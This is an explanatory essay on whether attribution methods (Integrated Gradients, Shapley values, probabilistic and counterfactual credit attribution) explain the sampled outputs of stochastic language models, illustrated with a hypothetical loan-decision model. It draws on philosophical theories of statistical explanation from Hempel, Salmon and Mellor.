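# Whether partial, non-necessitating explanations explain the sampled outputs of stochastic models

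## How a model draws an output, and what there is to explain

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word. To write a reply, the software that runs the model usually picks the next word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Researchers call such a model stochastic because chance affects what it produces. As a result, a chatbot often gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

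Chance makes a model's outputs harder to explain. People often explain an output with an attribution, a method or result that assigns the output, or a score of it, to parts of the input or to numbers inside the model. An attribution might trace the word "reject" to one sentence in a loan application. Usually, though, the only evidence is that the sentence changed the probability of "reject", and models sometimes produce improbable words instead of probable ones. Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum and what is offered to explain it the explanans. An attribution's explanans is fairly clear, but its explanandum is not, for reasons that depend on how a model gets from a prompt to a word.

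### From prompt to probabilities

Software called a tokenizer first splits the prompt, the text a user supplies, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens mostly match words in English but are generally smaller in German, where *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word title. Each model always draws the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

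The neural network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector at the last position can reflect the whole prompt.

The model uses that last vector to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens and a last vector of (1.0, 0.5). The token that looks up an order has its own vector, learned in training, of (2.0, 1.0). To get this token's logit, the model multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products, so 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. (The model also adds a learned constant for each token, which is zero in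 this case.) The same procedure gives 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request.

Logits can be negative and don't add up to one, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a positive number called the temperature. At T = 1, the toy agent's four logits give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, which reduces the leading token's share. With the same logits, the order lookup has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5 and 0.453 at T = 2.

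A token's probability depends on every logit, not just its own, because the softmax denominator includes them all. A sentence in the prompt can therefore make a token less probable without changing that token's logit, by raising the logit of a competing token.

### The draw

After the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a decoding rule selects one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a simplified model given the prompt "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, so greedy decoding produces "all" every time. Most systems sample instead, because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive prose. Sampling selects each token with the probability the model computed for it, so "the" comes up about one time in three.

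Hydari and Iqbal describe sampling a token as a lookup. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and outputs the token whose segment contains the number. In practice the number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. Some decoders first discard the least probable tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities, but the last step is the same.

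Each token comes out of two different processes, a division that Beckers makes explicit in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. The first takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token. It is deterministic, so the same text through the same network gives the same probabilities. The second process samples a token from those probabilities. The attention, the layers and whatever the model learned in training all belong to the first process. The second uses only the probabilities and would work the same way on a list of probabilities for tomorrow's weather.

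Greedy decoding, usually set by temperature 0, isn't always deterministic on shared servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give slightly different logits for the same prompt, and so a different reply. This variation changes the probabilities used in a draw, but it doesn't replace the draw. Users also can't always turn off sampling. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets, and developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quote an error message rejecting the setting.

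The chosen token then joins the text, and the computation runs again. After "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) points out that every generated token is first an output and then an input, so explaining "the output" involves several questions. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words it has already generated do much to make "noir" likely as the next token, while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. In Nguyen's measurements on short question answering, a standard attribution method put 29 percent of its weight on the model's own earlier tokens and 25 percent on the user's question. It would be a serious mistake to read those scores as measuring only the prompt's influence.

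Nguyen's experiments use greedy decoding, so their outputs don't depend on chance. A simpler case, in which a model samples a single token at random, isolates the other difficulty.

### The loan example

A hypothetical model reads loan applications and replies with one token: "reject", "refer" (pass the file to a human officer) or "approve". It samples at temperature 1. Two applications are identical except that one mentions a past default.

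| Answer | Probability with the default mentioned | Probability without it | Effect of the mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reject" | 0.60 | 0.20 | three times as probable |
| "refer" | 0.30 | 0.30 | no change |
| "approve" | 0.10 | 0.50 | one fifth as probable |

Suppose the model receives the application that mentions the default and draws "reject". Mentioning the default tripled the probability of that answer, and most people would readily cite it as the explanation. But one in five applications without a default also gets "reject", so nobody can be sure that this applicant would have avoided rejection without the default.

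If the model draws "approve" from the same application, it is wrong to say that the model approved the loan because of the default, since the default made approval less likely. But any explanation of why the probability of approval was as low as 0.10 has to mention the default, even though it seems to have no place in an explanation of the approval itself.

The probability of "refer" is 0.30 with or without the default, so the default will appear irrelevant to it under a method that measures changes in probability. The softmax formula shows how this can happen. In one set of logits that fits the table, the values of exp(z) for "reject", "refer" and "approve" are 6, 3 and 1 with the default, and 2, 3 and 5 without it. Both sets add up to 10, so "refer" keeps its share because "reject" gains exactly what "approve" loses. This balance holds only at temperature 1. With the same logits at temperature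 0.5, the default lowers the probability of "refer" from about 0.24 to 0.20, and at temperature 2 it raises it slightly, from about 0.32 to 0.33. The network computes the same logits at each temperature, so whether the default makes "refer" more likely, less likely or neither depends on a temperature that someone sets from outside the network.

### Three things one might explain

"Why did the model reject this application?" can be a question about why the model assigned probabilities of 0.60 to "reject", 0.30 to "refer" and 0.10 to "approve". The answer lies entirely in the deterministic process that produced those probabilities, which involves the prompt, the network's activations and learned weights, and the temperature. The question is hard to answer in practice because real networks are enormous, but it is otherwise an ordinary question. The answer is the same whichever token the model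 then draws.

The question can instead concern the event, the fact that the model drew "reject" on this occasion. If the model processes the identical application a thousand times, it will draw "reject" about 600 times, "refer" about 300 times and "approve" about 100 times. The explanation of the probabilities is the same for every run, even though the outputs differ.

The question can also be comparative. An applicant who hoped for a loan probably wants to know why the model drew "reject" rather than "approve", while someone who suspects that the file should have gone to a human officer wants to know why it drew "reject" rather than "refer". A fact that is relevant to one of these questions may not be equally relevant to the other.

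Attribution reports tend not to separate explaining a model's probabilities from explaining the particular output it drew. A developer tuning the model for the next ten thousand applicants mostly needs the probabilities. An applicant gets one answer to one application, and it is much less obvious that they were asking about probabilities.

### Missing detail and leftover chance

Two complaints about attributions sound alike but call for different remedies. The first is that an attribution is partial, meaning that it leaves out some of what bears on the outcome or accounts for only some of the outcome's features. For example, "The application mentioned a default" omits the applicant's income, the instructions to the model and everything the network computed between input and output.

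The other complaint is that the explanation could be true even if the outcome had not occurred. Philosophers call an explanation necessitating if its truth guarantees the outcome, and non-necessitating if it does not. The mention of the default is non-necessitating as well as partial, since four in ten applications that contain it get some other answer.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose researchers understood the loan model perfectly and could list every weight and activation and say what each contributed to the 0.60. Their explanation would completely account for everything before the draw, but there would still be a 40 percent chance of a different answer. If the model instead used greedy decoding, they could explain its answer by saying that "reject" had the highest probability and that the model always outputs the token with the highest probability.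 This explanation guarantees the answer, but it is badly partial because it leaves out why "reject" had the highest probability.

Better interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside networks, can therefore address only the first complaint, that an attribution leaves out part of the mechanism. The second complaint is that the answer might have been different anyway. Even a full list of weights and activations doesn't address that, unless it also includes the number supplied by the random draw.

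### The answer or only its probability

When an attribution correctly shows that the default raised the probability of "reject" from 0.20 to 0.60, and the model then draws "reject", the dispute is over whether the attribution explains the answer or only why the answer had a probability of 0.60.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) blurs the difference between explaining a response's probability and explaining why the model produced that response. It scores a prompt token by taking the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the response given the full prompt divided by its probability when that token is unknown, averaged over possible replacements. In a simplified version for the loan example, where the only alternative is the default-free application, the mention of the default scores log(0.60/0.20), or about 1.1, for "reject",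 0 for "refer" and about −1.6 for "approve". Both parts of the ratio are probabilities, so anyone could compute the score for a response that the model never produced. The paper nonetheless says that the scores give an idea of which tokens were "the chief perpetrators of the response". That phrase implies that the tokens produced the response, which a ratio of probabilities does not establish. Elsewhere the paper is more careful, saying that it concerns only the distribution of text and makes no claim about the model's "decision process".

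Methods that change the prompt and observe the output raise the same question. For a deterministic model, Beckers notes, a slightly different prompt explains an output if it would have led to a substantially different output. For a stochastic model, Beckers proposes asking whether the changed prompt has a large probability of leading to a different output. Deleting the default from an application that got "reject" gives a probability of 0.80, so the test seems to work. Deleting it from one that got "refer" gives 0.70, which is also large. But that probability was 0.70 before the deletion too, so the test, read literally, would wrongly imply that the default affects "refer". The obvious fix is to compare the probabilities before and after the deletion, but the test then measures a change in probability, as the attribution score did.

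Defenders of attribution can reply that this is as it should be. If an outcome is a matter of chance, we can explain only how large the chance was and what made it that large, and asking for more amounts to denying that the outcome was chancy. Critics point to the thousand identical applications. The default was present both in the 600 that ended in "reject" and in the 100 that ended in "approve", so it can hardly explain why an application got one result rather than the other.

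The approved applications raise a difficulty for both sides. A defender who says that the probabilities and their sources explain "reject" has to decide whether the same facts also explain "approve" on the runs where the model gave that output, which had a one-in-ten chance. A critic who says that only the draw separates the two groups has to accept that the default explains none of the 600 rejections, even though removing it from the applications would have prevented about 400 of them.

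## What an attribution score explains

An input attribution method divides a number among the parts of an input. A sampled token such as "reject" isn't a number, so to apply the method to a language model, one must first choose a number to represent the token, usually its logit, probability or log-probability. The model computes all three before sampling, so they would be the same if it had sampled a different token.

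### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method. The method treats a network as a function F that takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and returns a single number, such as the probability of a label. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image or, for text, a set of vectors filled with zeros.

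The obvious way to score an input is by its gradient, which is how fast F changes when that input changes slightly. But gradients mislead where F has levelled off. In the paper's example, F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x accounts for the whole rise. Integrated Gradients instead moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

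IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores satisfy an identity that the paper calls completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attribution scores add up to the difference between the function F at the actual input and F at the baseline. If F is the probability of "reject", the scores divide up a difference between two probabilities, and their sum does not depend on which output is sampled.

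In the loan example, a variable can represent the path from 0 (no default mentioned) to 1 (default mentioned). If the logits change steadily along this path, the probability of "refer" rises from 0.30 to nearly 0.35 around the middle, then falls back to 0.30. The gradient at the end of the path is about −0.15, so a plain gradient method would give the default a negative score for "refer". Integrated Gradients accumulates the gradient along the whole path, so the rise and fall cancel and the score is zero.

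Sundararajan and his co-authors say that completeness is clearly desirable when people use a network's score as a quantity, as an insurer does in setting a premium, and not only to pick the top label. In the first case the score is the decision, and in the second the highest score determines it. But when a model samples its answer, a probability of 0.60 is not the answer and does not determine it.

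### The default on two scales

With only one difference between the two loan applications, the mention of the default receives the whole change in whatever number the analyst picks.

| Answer | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | What the score suggests about the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reject" | +0.40 | about +1.10 | it counts towards this answer |
| "refer" | 0 | 0 | it is irrelevant |
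| "approve" | −0.40 | about −1.61 | it counts against this answer |

The two scales give effects the same direction but different sizes. Changes in probability always sum to zero across the answers, so by that measure the default raises the probability of rejection by exactly as much as it lowers the probability of approval. On the log scale, its effect on approval is larger. Because the log scale measures ratios, it can also give a high score to a small change in the probability of a rare outcome. An answer whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.003 would also score +1.10, although it would appear in only two more runs per thousand.

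Philosophers have used the first scale to measure causation. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) attributes this measure to Ellery Eells, who required a cause to make its effect more probable than it would be without the cause. A negative value traditionally indicates a preventive cause, though on another interpretation it indicates no cause. The default does not explain an approval under either interpretation.

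The draw only determines which row of the table people look at afterwards.

### The Attribution Contract

The same method gives different scores depending on which number is chosen, so Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with an Attribution Contract, which states what the attribution explains. The contract has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE.

| Element | What the analyst states | In the loan example |
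|---|---|---|
| Score | the number to divide up | the log-probability of "reject" |
| Conditioning | what stays fixed | the rest of the application |
| Output | what the attribution is meant to explain | the token "reject" |
| Process | how the model generates text | one computation, then one draw |
| Eligible features | what can receive a share | the mention of the default |

The contract lists the score and the output separately, which is useful here because the arithmetic divides up only the score. For a sampled token, somebody still has to argue that explaining the score explains the output. The random number could in principle appear among the eligible features, since Nguyen allows features of the generation process as well as parts of the text. None of the settings for ordinary language models that Nguyen works through includes it. (An analyst can also make activations eligible, or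 score the difference between two tokens' logits.)

Nguyen's main worry is a different mismatch, the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false claim. An analyst runs an attribution on the false word, finds that most of the weight falls on the summary's preceding words, and concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. This doesn't follow, because the attribution was for predicting the next word from all the text so far. To find which part of the document accounts for the error, the analyst has to hold the earlier summary fixed and divide the score among the document's words alone.

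The split mentioned earlier comes from running Integrated Gradients on a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own tokens received 29 percent of the attribution, the question 25 percent, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10 percent. The other 36 percent went to formatting tokens, largely to a start marker with no content. When Nguyen held the answer's earlier tokens fixed, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

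Changing only the score, between a token's probability and its log-probability, also changed how the parts of the prompt ranked. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The logarithm rescales each gradient by an amount that varies along the path, so the accumulated attributions can come out in a different order.

Nguyen used greedy decoding, so randomness can't account for these disagreements. A model that samples would have the same problems, plus others that come from sampling.

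Completeness, the property that attributions add up to the change in the score they explain, can fail too. Nguyen's model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline. With 200 steps along that path, the sum of the attributions typically missed the true change by 47 percent, or by 17 percent when Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed. The rankings were still a decent guide to what moves the score, since deleting tokens in the order of their attributions beat a random order for 91 percent of the targets.

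### Averaging over possible prompts

An all-zero baseline doesn't correspond to any text a model would receive. The Bayes-rule attribution of Shilpika and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging over possible replacements for a token, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only forwards, so it doesn't directly give the probability of a word in the middle of a sentence given the words that follow. The method calculates this using Bayes' rule, a formula for reversing conditional probabilities. It multiplies each candidate's probability given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given the candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

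Because the original token is among the candidates, a score near zero may mean that the token has no influence, or that a reader could have guessed it from the rest of the application. Suppose the mention of the default is a single token that is either present or absent, and the rest of the application makes it 90 percent likely, perhaps because it discusses a repayment plan. The average probability of "reject" is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56, and the mention scores log(0.60/0.56), or about 0.07. If the rest of the application makes the mention only 20 percent likely, the average is 0.28 and the score is about 0.76. In both cases, removing the mention would cut the probability of rejection from 0.60 to 0.20.

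Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight small models and seven prompts. They generated some responses by greedy decoding. For the others, they sampled each model 500 times per prompt and kept the most frequent response. They then fed each response back through the model and recorded the probability of each token, with no further sampling.

As expected from the arithmetic, tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from their surroundings. The exceptions came from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and the researchers take these as a sign of incomplete training. When they replaced high-scoring tokens with plausible alternatives, the models seldom gave the original response. A negative score meant that replacing the token would make the response more likely. In a prompt that began with "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched, part of the word "Passage"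 scored below zero for one model. Changing the word to "Sentence" turned the model's garbled, greedily decoded reply into a clear one.

These findings are useful for showing what responses are sensitive to, but explaining only the most frequent of 500 samples favours the method. Applied to the loan model, this procedure would always select "reject" and never the approvals, which the explanation has difficulty accounting for. The paper's tests of faithfulness have a similar limit. They remove or replace tokens and measure how far the probability of the same fixed response falls, so a method could pass all of them without explaining why the model sampled that response rather than another.

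### Turning text into numbers

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that works with or without probabilities. It starts with large units such as sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, which limits the computation. At each stage it drops parts of the input, runs the model on what remains, and converts the result to a number using a function the paper calls a scalarizer.

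If probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original response's tokens:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered input, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original response. In the simplest version, a part's score is the drop in S when that part is missing. For the one-token loan reply, this gives the default a score of +1.10, as before.

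Without probabilities, the scalarizer measures how similar the new output is to the original output. In the paper's example, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. When the sentence about Houston is removed, the model replies that the answer isn't in the context, and the similarity is 0.01. When the sentence is shortened to "Born in Houston", the model replies that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4.

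In an earlier version of the same paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that explanations based on log-probabilities performed best across different automated tests. Yet when they showed both kinds of explanation to 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought the text-similarity version better explained how the model produced its summary. People's judgments about what explains an output are evidently a poor guide to which number a method has divided among the parts of the input.

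MExGen's formulas treat the model as a function with one output per input, which suits greedy decoding. If the model samples, each similarity depends on a newly sampled output. If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for a different one, the default's average score for "refer" is 0.70, the same misleading figure as under Beckers's test. As with that test, rerunning the unaltered application as well corrects the problem, because changes due to chance then appear on both sides of the comparison.

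*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses how sampling affects Shapley values, another common way to divide a number among the parts of a prompt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a part's Shapley value as its expected contribution when the parts are added in random order. For a deterministic model, the values add up to the difference between the full prompt and an empty one, because every intermediate combination of parts enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the software reruns a stochastic model each time a combination appears, the two results may differ, and then the terms don't cancel.

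Naudot and colleagues make the values add up again by storing the first output for each combination and reusing it, but the total is then a difference between stored draws. If the stored answer is "reject" both with and without the default, the default scores 0. If the stored answer without it happens to be "approve", the default scores 1. Both results satisfy the Shapley rules. Averaging over many reruns would bring the score back to +0.40, which is a change in probability.

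### Crediting a source for a sampled text

Some researchers want to replace the score with a plain statement that a source mattered. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to end an answer by naming any outside information that measurements show was influential, followed by "I would not have given this answer without it". Influence on a probability can't support that claim about a sampled answer, because the model might have given the same answer without the information, just as one in five applications without a default still ends in "reject".

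*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) studies a more careful standard, which Livni and three co-authors introduced in 2024. A model draws on a set of documents and lists the ones it credits along with its text. Among the runs in which it does not credit a given document, the texts must be distributed almost as they would be if the model had never had that document. Two parameters, ε and δ, set how much deviation the standard allows, and when both are zero the distributions must match exactly.

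We can apply the exact version to the loan example by treating the mention of the default as the document. Suppose a thousand runs produce 600 rejections, 300 referrals and 100 approvals. The uncredited runs must have the same distribution of outcomes as runs without the default, half of which are approvals. With only 100 approvals, there can be at most 200 uncredited runs: 100 approvals, 60 referrals and 40 rejections. The model must credit the default in the other 800, including 240 of the 300 referrals, even though the default doesn't change the probability of referral. Nothing distinguishes those 240 referrals from the 60 uncredited ones. The standard constrains how credit is distributed over many runs but doesn't identify the runs in which the default made a difference.

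Cohen and Zhang prove two negative results about the standard. The first is that a model can meet it exactly at every token and miss it badly for the whole text. Their counterexample uses two tokens, a and b:

- The first token is a with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise b. The document has no effect on this step, so the model gives no credit.
- After a, the model without the document always draws b. With the document, it draws b without credit half the time and a with credit half the time.
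- After b, the model always draws a, and it credits the document whenever it has it.

Every step passes, but the only text that appears without credit is "ab". So "ab" makes up 100 percent of uncredited texts, though the model would produce it 1 percent of the time without the document.

The second result is about adding credit to an existing model without changing the texts it produces. Cohen and Zhang show that if δ is zero and the credits must be close to the minimum, any program that can only query the model needs a number of queries that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the length of the text. In their proof, the document influences the model only after one secret string of ℓ bits, and finding that string takes on the order of 2^ℓ queries.

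The same construction leads Cohen and Zhang to doubt the definition itself. Starting from an empty prompt, the document changes the distribution of texts by at most 2^−ℓ, which is undetectable for long texts, yet even the best possible scheme must credit it in a constant share of runs. As in the loan example, the document makes a certain text rarer, but the uncredited runs must contain their full share of that text, so most of the credit goes to runs that produced something else. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether allowing a positive δ would help.

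### Whether the probability is enough

A defender of attribution can accept all of this and reply that only the probability needs explaining. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) supports this reply. It draws on the theory of induction to conclude that a language model's output should be a probability distribution over tokens, not a single token. On that view, sampling a token is something people do with the output afterwards, so an attribution that explains the probabilities explains the whole output.

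For some purposes this is clearly right. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses a language model to simulate demand for consumer goods, and compares the model's probabilities with its sampled choices over 1,000 runs. For Pampers nappies at one price, the two gave almost the same average market share at temperature 1, but the sampled choices varied far more. A researcher who wants the market share can treat the individual draws as noise around it, and doesn't need to know why the model picked a rival brand on one particular run.

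But if the distribution is the output, attributions should cover all of it, so the loan report should contain all three rows of the table whichever answer the applicant received. In practice, analysts score the sampled token. The defender can consistently reply that the draw only determines which row to look at, but then the reader's question still started from the sampling of that token.

Explaining only the probabilities is harder when the output is longer. Suppose the loan model adds a sentence of reasons after its answer. The probabilities for that sentence depend on whether the model drew "reject" or "approve", so an explanation of them has to cite that draw. Someone who holds that draws need no explanation must then use an unexplained draw to explain the later probabilities.

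The defender can avoid this by explaining the probability of the whole text given the prompt. But such probabilities are tiny. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁴. Showing that the default tripled that figure does little to explain why this text appeared, since the same could be true of countless other texts. It would be better to explain the probability of a whole class of texts, such as all replies that refuse the loan, because that can be large. But the log-probability of one exact wording doesn't measure it, and estimating it usually means resampling.

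So the reply works for people who use a model's outputs in bulk, provided they choose the right probability. It doesn't show that the applicant is confused to ask about one rejection. The lender could have based its decision on the probabilities, for instance by always taking the most probable answer, but it chose to decide each application by a single draw, and the applicant is bound by the result.

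## Whether an explanation must make its outcome certain, likely or more likely

A lender can tell a rejected applicant that mentioning a past default tripled the probability of the output "reject". Whether that explains the rejection depends partly on how strongly an explanation has to support its outcome. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1940s, mostly using diseases, coins and radioactive atoms as examples. Some say an explanation must make its outcome certain, and some say it must make the outcome highly probable. Others say it must change the outcome's probability, or just state that probability correctly, however low.

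### Certainty

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"). Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* quotes one of Hempel's examples, in which a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. If those premises are true, the flame has to turn yellow.

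A deduction can fit the model without explaining its conclusion. In another of Salmon's examples, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the conclusion follows, but the pills don't explain it, since men who don't take them don't become pregnant either. So guaranteeing an outcome isn't enough to explain it. A guarantee could still be necessary, and if it is, the application and the network can't explain "reject", because together they leave a 40 percent chance of another answer.

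Peter van Inwagen published an argument in 1983 that bears on this requirement, although its target was the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every truth has an explanation. Pruss (2009), in *Modal Fatalism*, calls the argument "influential and elegant". It concerns contingent truths, meaning truths that could have been false:

1. Let P be the conjunction of all contingent truths. P is itself contingent, since it would have been false if any part of it had been.
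2. Suppose that something, Q, explains P. Q is either contingent or necessary.
3. If Q is contingent, it is part of P. In explaining P it then explains itself, which no contingent truth can do.
4. If Q is necessary, and explanations entail what they explain, then P follows from a necessary truth. That makes P necessary, but P is contingent.

So if every truth had an explanation that entailed it, nothing would be contingent, and the loan model could not have answered differently.

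Pruss (2002), in *Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit*, defends the principle of sufficient reason by denying that explanations must entail what they explain. The law of gravitation and the planets' initial positions and velocities explain why their orbits are elliptical, even though another force could have pushed the planets off course. Pruss also imagines a dog that doesn't bark because nothing happens that could make it bark. This is a good explanation of the dog's silence, but it doesn't rule out a bark with no cause unless causeless events are impossible.

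These examples are weaker than they look, because filling the gap in a partial explanation can also make it necessitating. If we add that no other force acted on the planets, for instance, their orbits follow. Pruss has a better example in free choice as libertarians about free will understand it. They hold that a person's whole state of mind before a choice is compatible with choosing either way, but they deny that the choice is merely random. Pruss concludes that they must either accept that the state of mind explains the choice without entailing it, or treat a free choice as very nearly explaining itself. Nobody would say that a sampler's draw explains itself, so only the first option, explanation without entailment, is available for the loan model.

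There is another way out, which is to accept that some truths have no explanation. For one random answer from a loan model, that is hardly a great sacrifice. Van Inwagen's argument therefore shows that we can't have entailing explanations of everything, not that we should settle for weaker ones. A more practical reason to drop the certainty requirement is that it would disqualify smoking as an explanation of anybody's lung cancer, since many smokers never get the disease. (Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point about causes, which she thought could produce their effects without necessitating them.)

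### High probability

Hempel came to accept explanations that fall short of certainty. In what he called inductive-statistical explanation, a statistical law replaces the universal one:

- The probability that an F is a G is r.
- This individual is an F.
- So, with probability r, this individual is a G.

Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, counts a statistical argument as an explanation only if r, the probability it gives its outcome, is "sufficiently close to 1", though he sets no single minimum for all cases. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, recounts Hempel's main example, which explains a patient's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection by the facts that the patient took penicillin and that most people who take it for such infections recover quickly.

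But some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin. If the patient had one of those, a quick recovery was unlikely, even though most patients on penicillin recover. Hempel illustrates the problem with malaria. Suppose that 90 percent of people infected with the parasite contract the disease, and that 95 percent of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. Jones is infected and also has the gene. One argument gives a probability of 0.9 that Jones contracts malaria, another gives 0.95 that he doesn't, and the premises of both are true. One of these arguments could therefore be used to explain the outcome whether or not Jones contracted malaria.

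This can't happen with deductions, because a law about all Fs also holds for every narrower group of Fs. Hempel added a requirement of maximal specificity for statistical explanations. Roughly, we may use the probability for a class only if we don't know that Jones belongs to a narrower class with a different probability. If 95 percent of infected people with the gene also escape malaria, the argument from infection alone fails, and we can explain only why Jones stayed healthy.

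For the loan model, the requirement means an explainer must use everything they know about the application, not just the default. If they knew the sampler's random number, they would have to include that too, and the probability would become 1 or 0. Without it, the highest probability is 0.60, which isn't close to 1, so none of the three answers has an explanation under Hempel's model.

Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, agrees with Hempel that an explanation must make its outcome highly probable, but rejects Hempel's reason. Hempel treated explanations as inferences, and a good inference makes its conclusion probable. Mellor points out that people who ask why something happened already know that it happened, so they don't need to infer it. They ask because, for all they know, it could have failed to happen. A cause that guarantees the event rules out that possibility, and facts that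 make the event probable make that possibility less likely.

Mellor also holds that nothing explains an event if it would equally have explained the event not happening. He therefore sets the threshold at ½, above which the facts make an event more likely to happen than not. By this standard, the loan model's probabilities explain "reject", at 0.60, but not "refer" or "approve".

For Mellor, an explanation explains a fact about an event, not the whole event. Suppose a fair coin lands tails ten times in a row. The chance that ten tosses will not all be heads is 1,023 in 1,024, so the coin's fairness explains why they weren't all heads, but it doesn't explain why they were all tails, which had a chance of 1 in 1,024. Similarly, when the loan model draws "refer", its probabilities explain why the answer wasn't "approve" but not why it was "refer".

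On Mellor's view, the prompt does not explain a long reply's exact wording but may well explain why the reply refuses the loan, which is a sensible way to treat long texts. The drawback is that a slight change in how we describe the outcome can remove an explanation. If the model had two words for refusal, "reject" and "decline", and gave each a probability of 0.30, we could explain the refusal but not the choice of either word. That may be the right result for someone who wonders about the wording, but it is odd for an applicant who reads "reject" and just wants to know why the model refused.

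### The paresis case

Michael Scriven's 1959 example of paresis is the best-known objection to any high-probability requirement. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier infection went untreated. Salmon reports that only about 25 percent of those people develop it. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not get paresis, but if the patient does get it, the doctor will still say that syphilis explains it.

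Mellor replies that "explain" is ambiguous. Syphilis helps to explain paresis in the sense that it makes paresis more probable than it would otherwise have been. In what Mellor considers the more fundamental sense, syphilis doesn't explain paresis unless the probability of paresis is above ½. This reply keeps the threshold of ½, but it implies that doctors don't really have an explanation of paresis, and most people would say that they do.

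Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so any given atom is very unlikely to decay in a particular minute. Yet if a single atom decays in a lump of uranium and lead, it is informative that the atom was uranium. According to current physics, no hidden difference separates that atom from the uranium atoms that did not decay. Salmon uses this example to answer the suspicion that the syphilis explanation satisfies us only because we expect medicine to find whatever separates the unlucky 25 percent from the rest.

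Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, accepts that syphilis explains paresis but thinks that the 25 percent chance of paresis given syphilis plays no part in the explanation. Nobody gets paresis without syphilis, so this patient would not have had paresis without it. To show that this is what matters, Woodward imagines a case in which another cause would give the patient a 10 percent chance of paresis by itself, and syphilis raises the chance to 35 percent. Syphilis is now followed by paresis more often than in the real case, but the patient might have developed paresis anyway. Without further information, we can't conclude that syphilis caused or explains it.

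The loan example resembles Woodward's altered case rather than the real disease, because the model also rejects one in five applications without a default. Paresis shows that an explanation can leave its outcome improbable, but it doesn't support the claim that the default explains a particular rejection. It would support that claim if the model never rejected applications without a default.

### A change in probability

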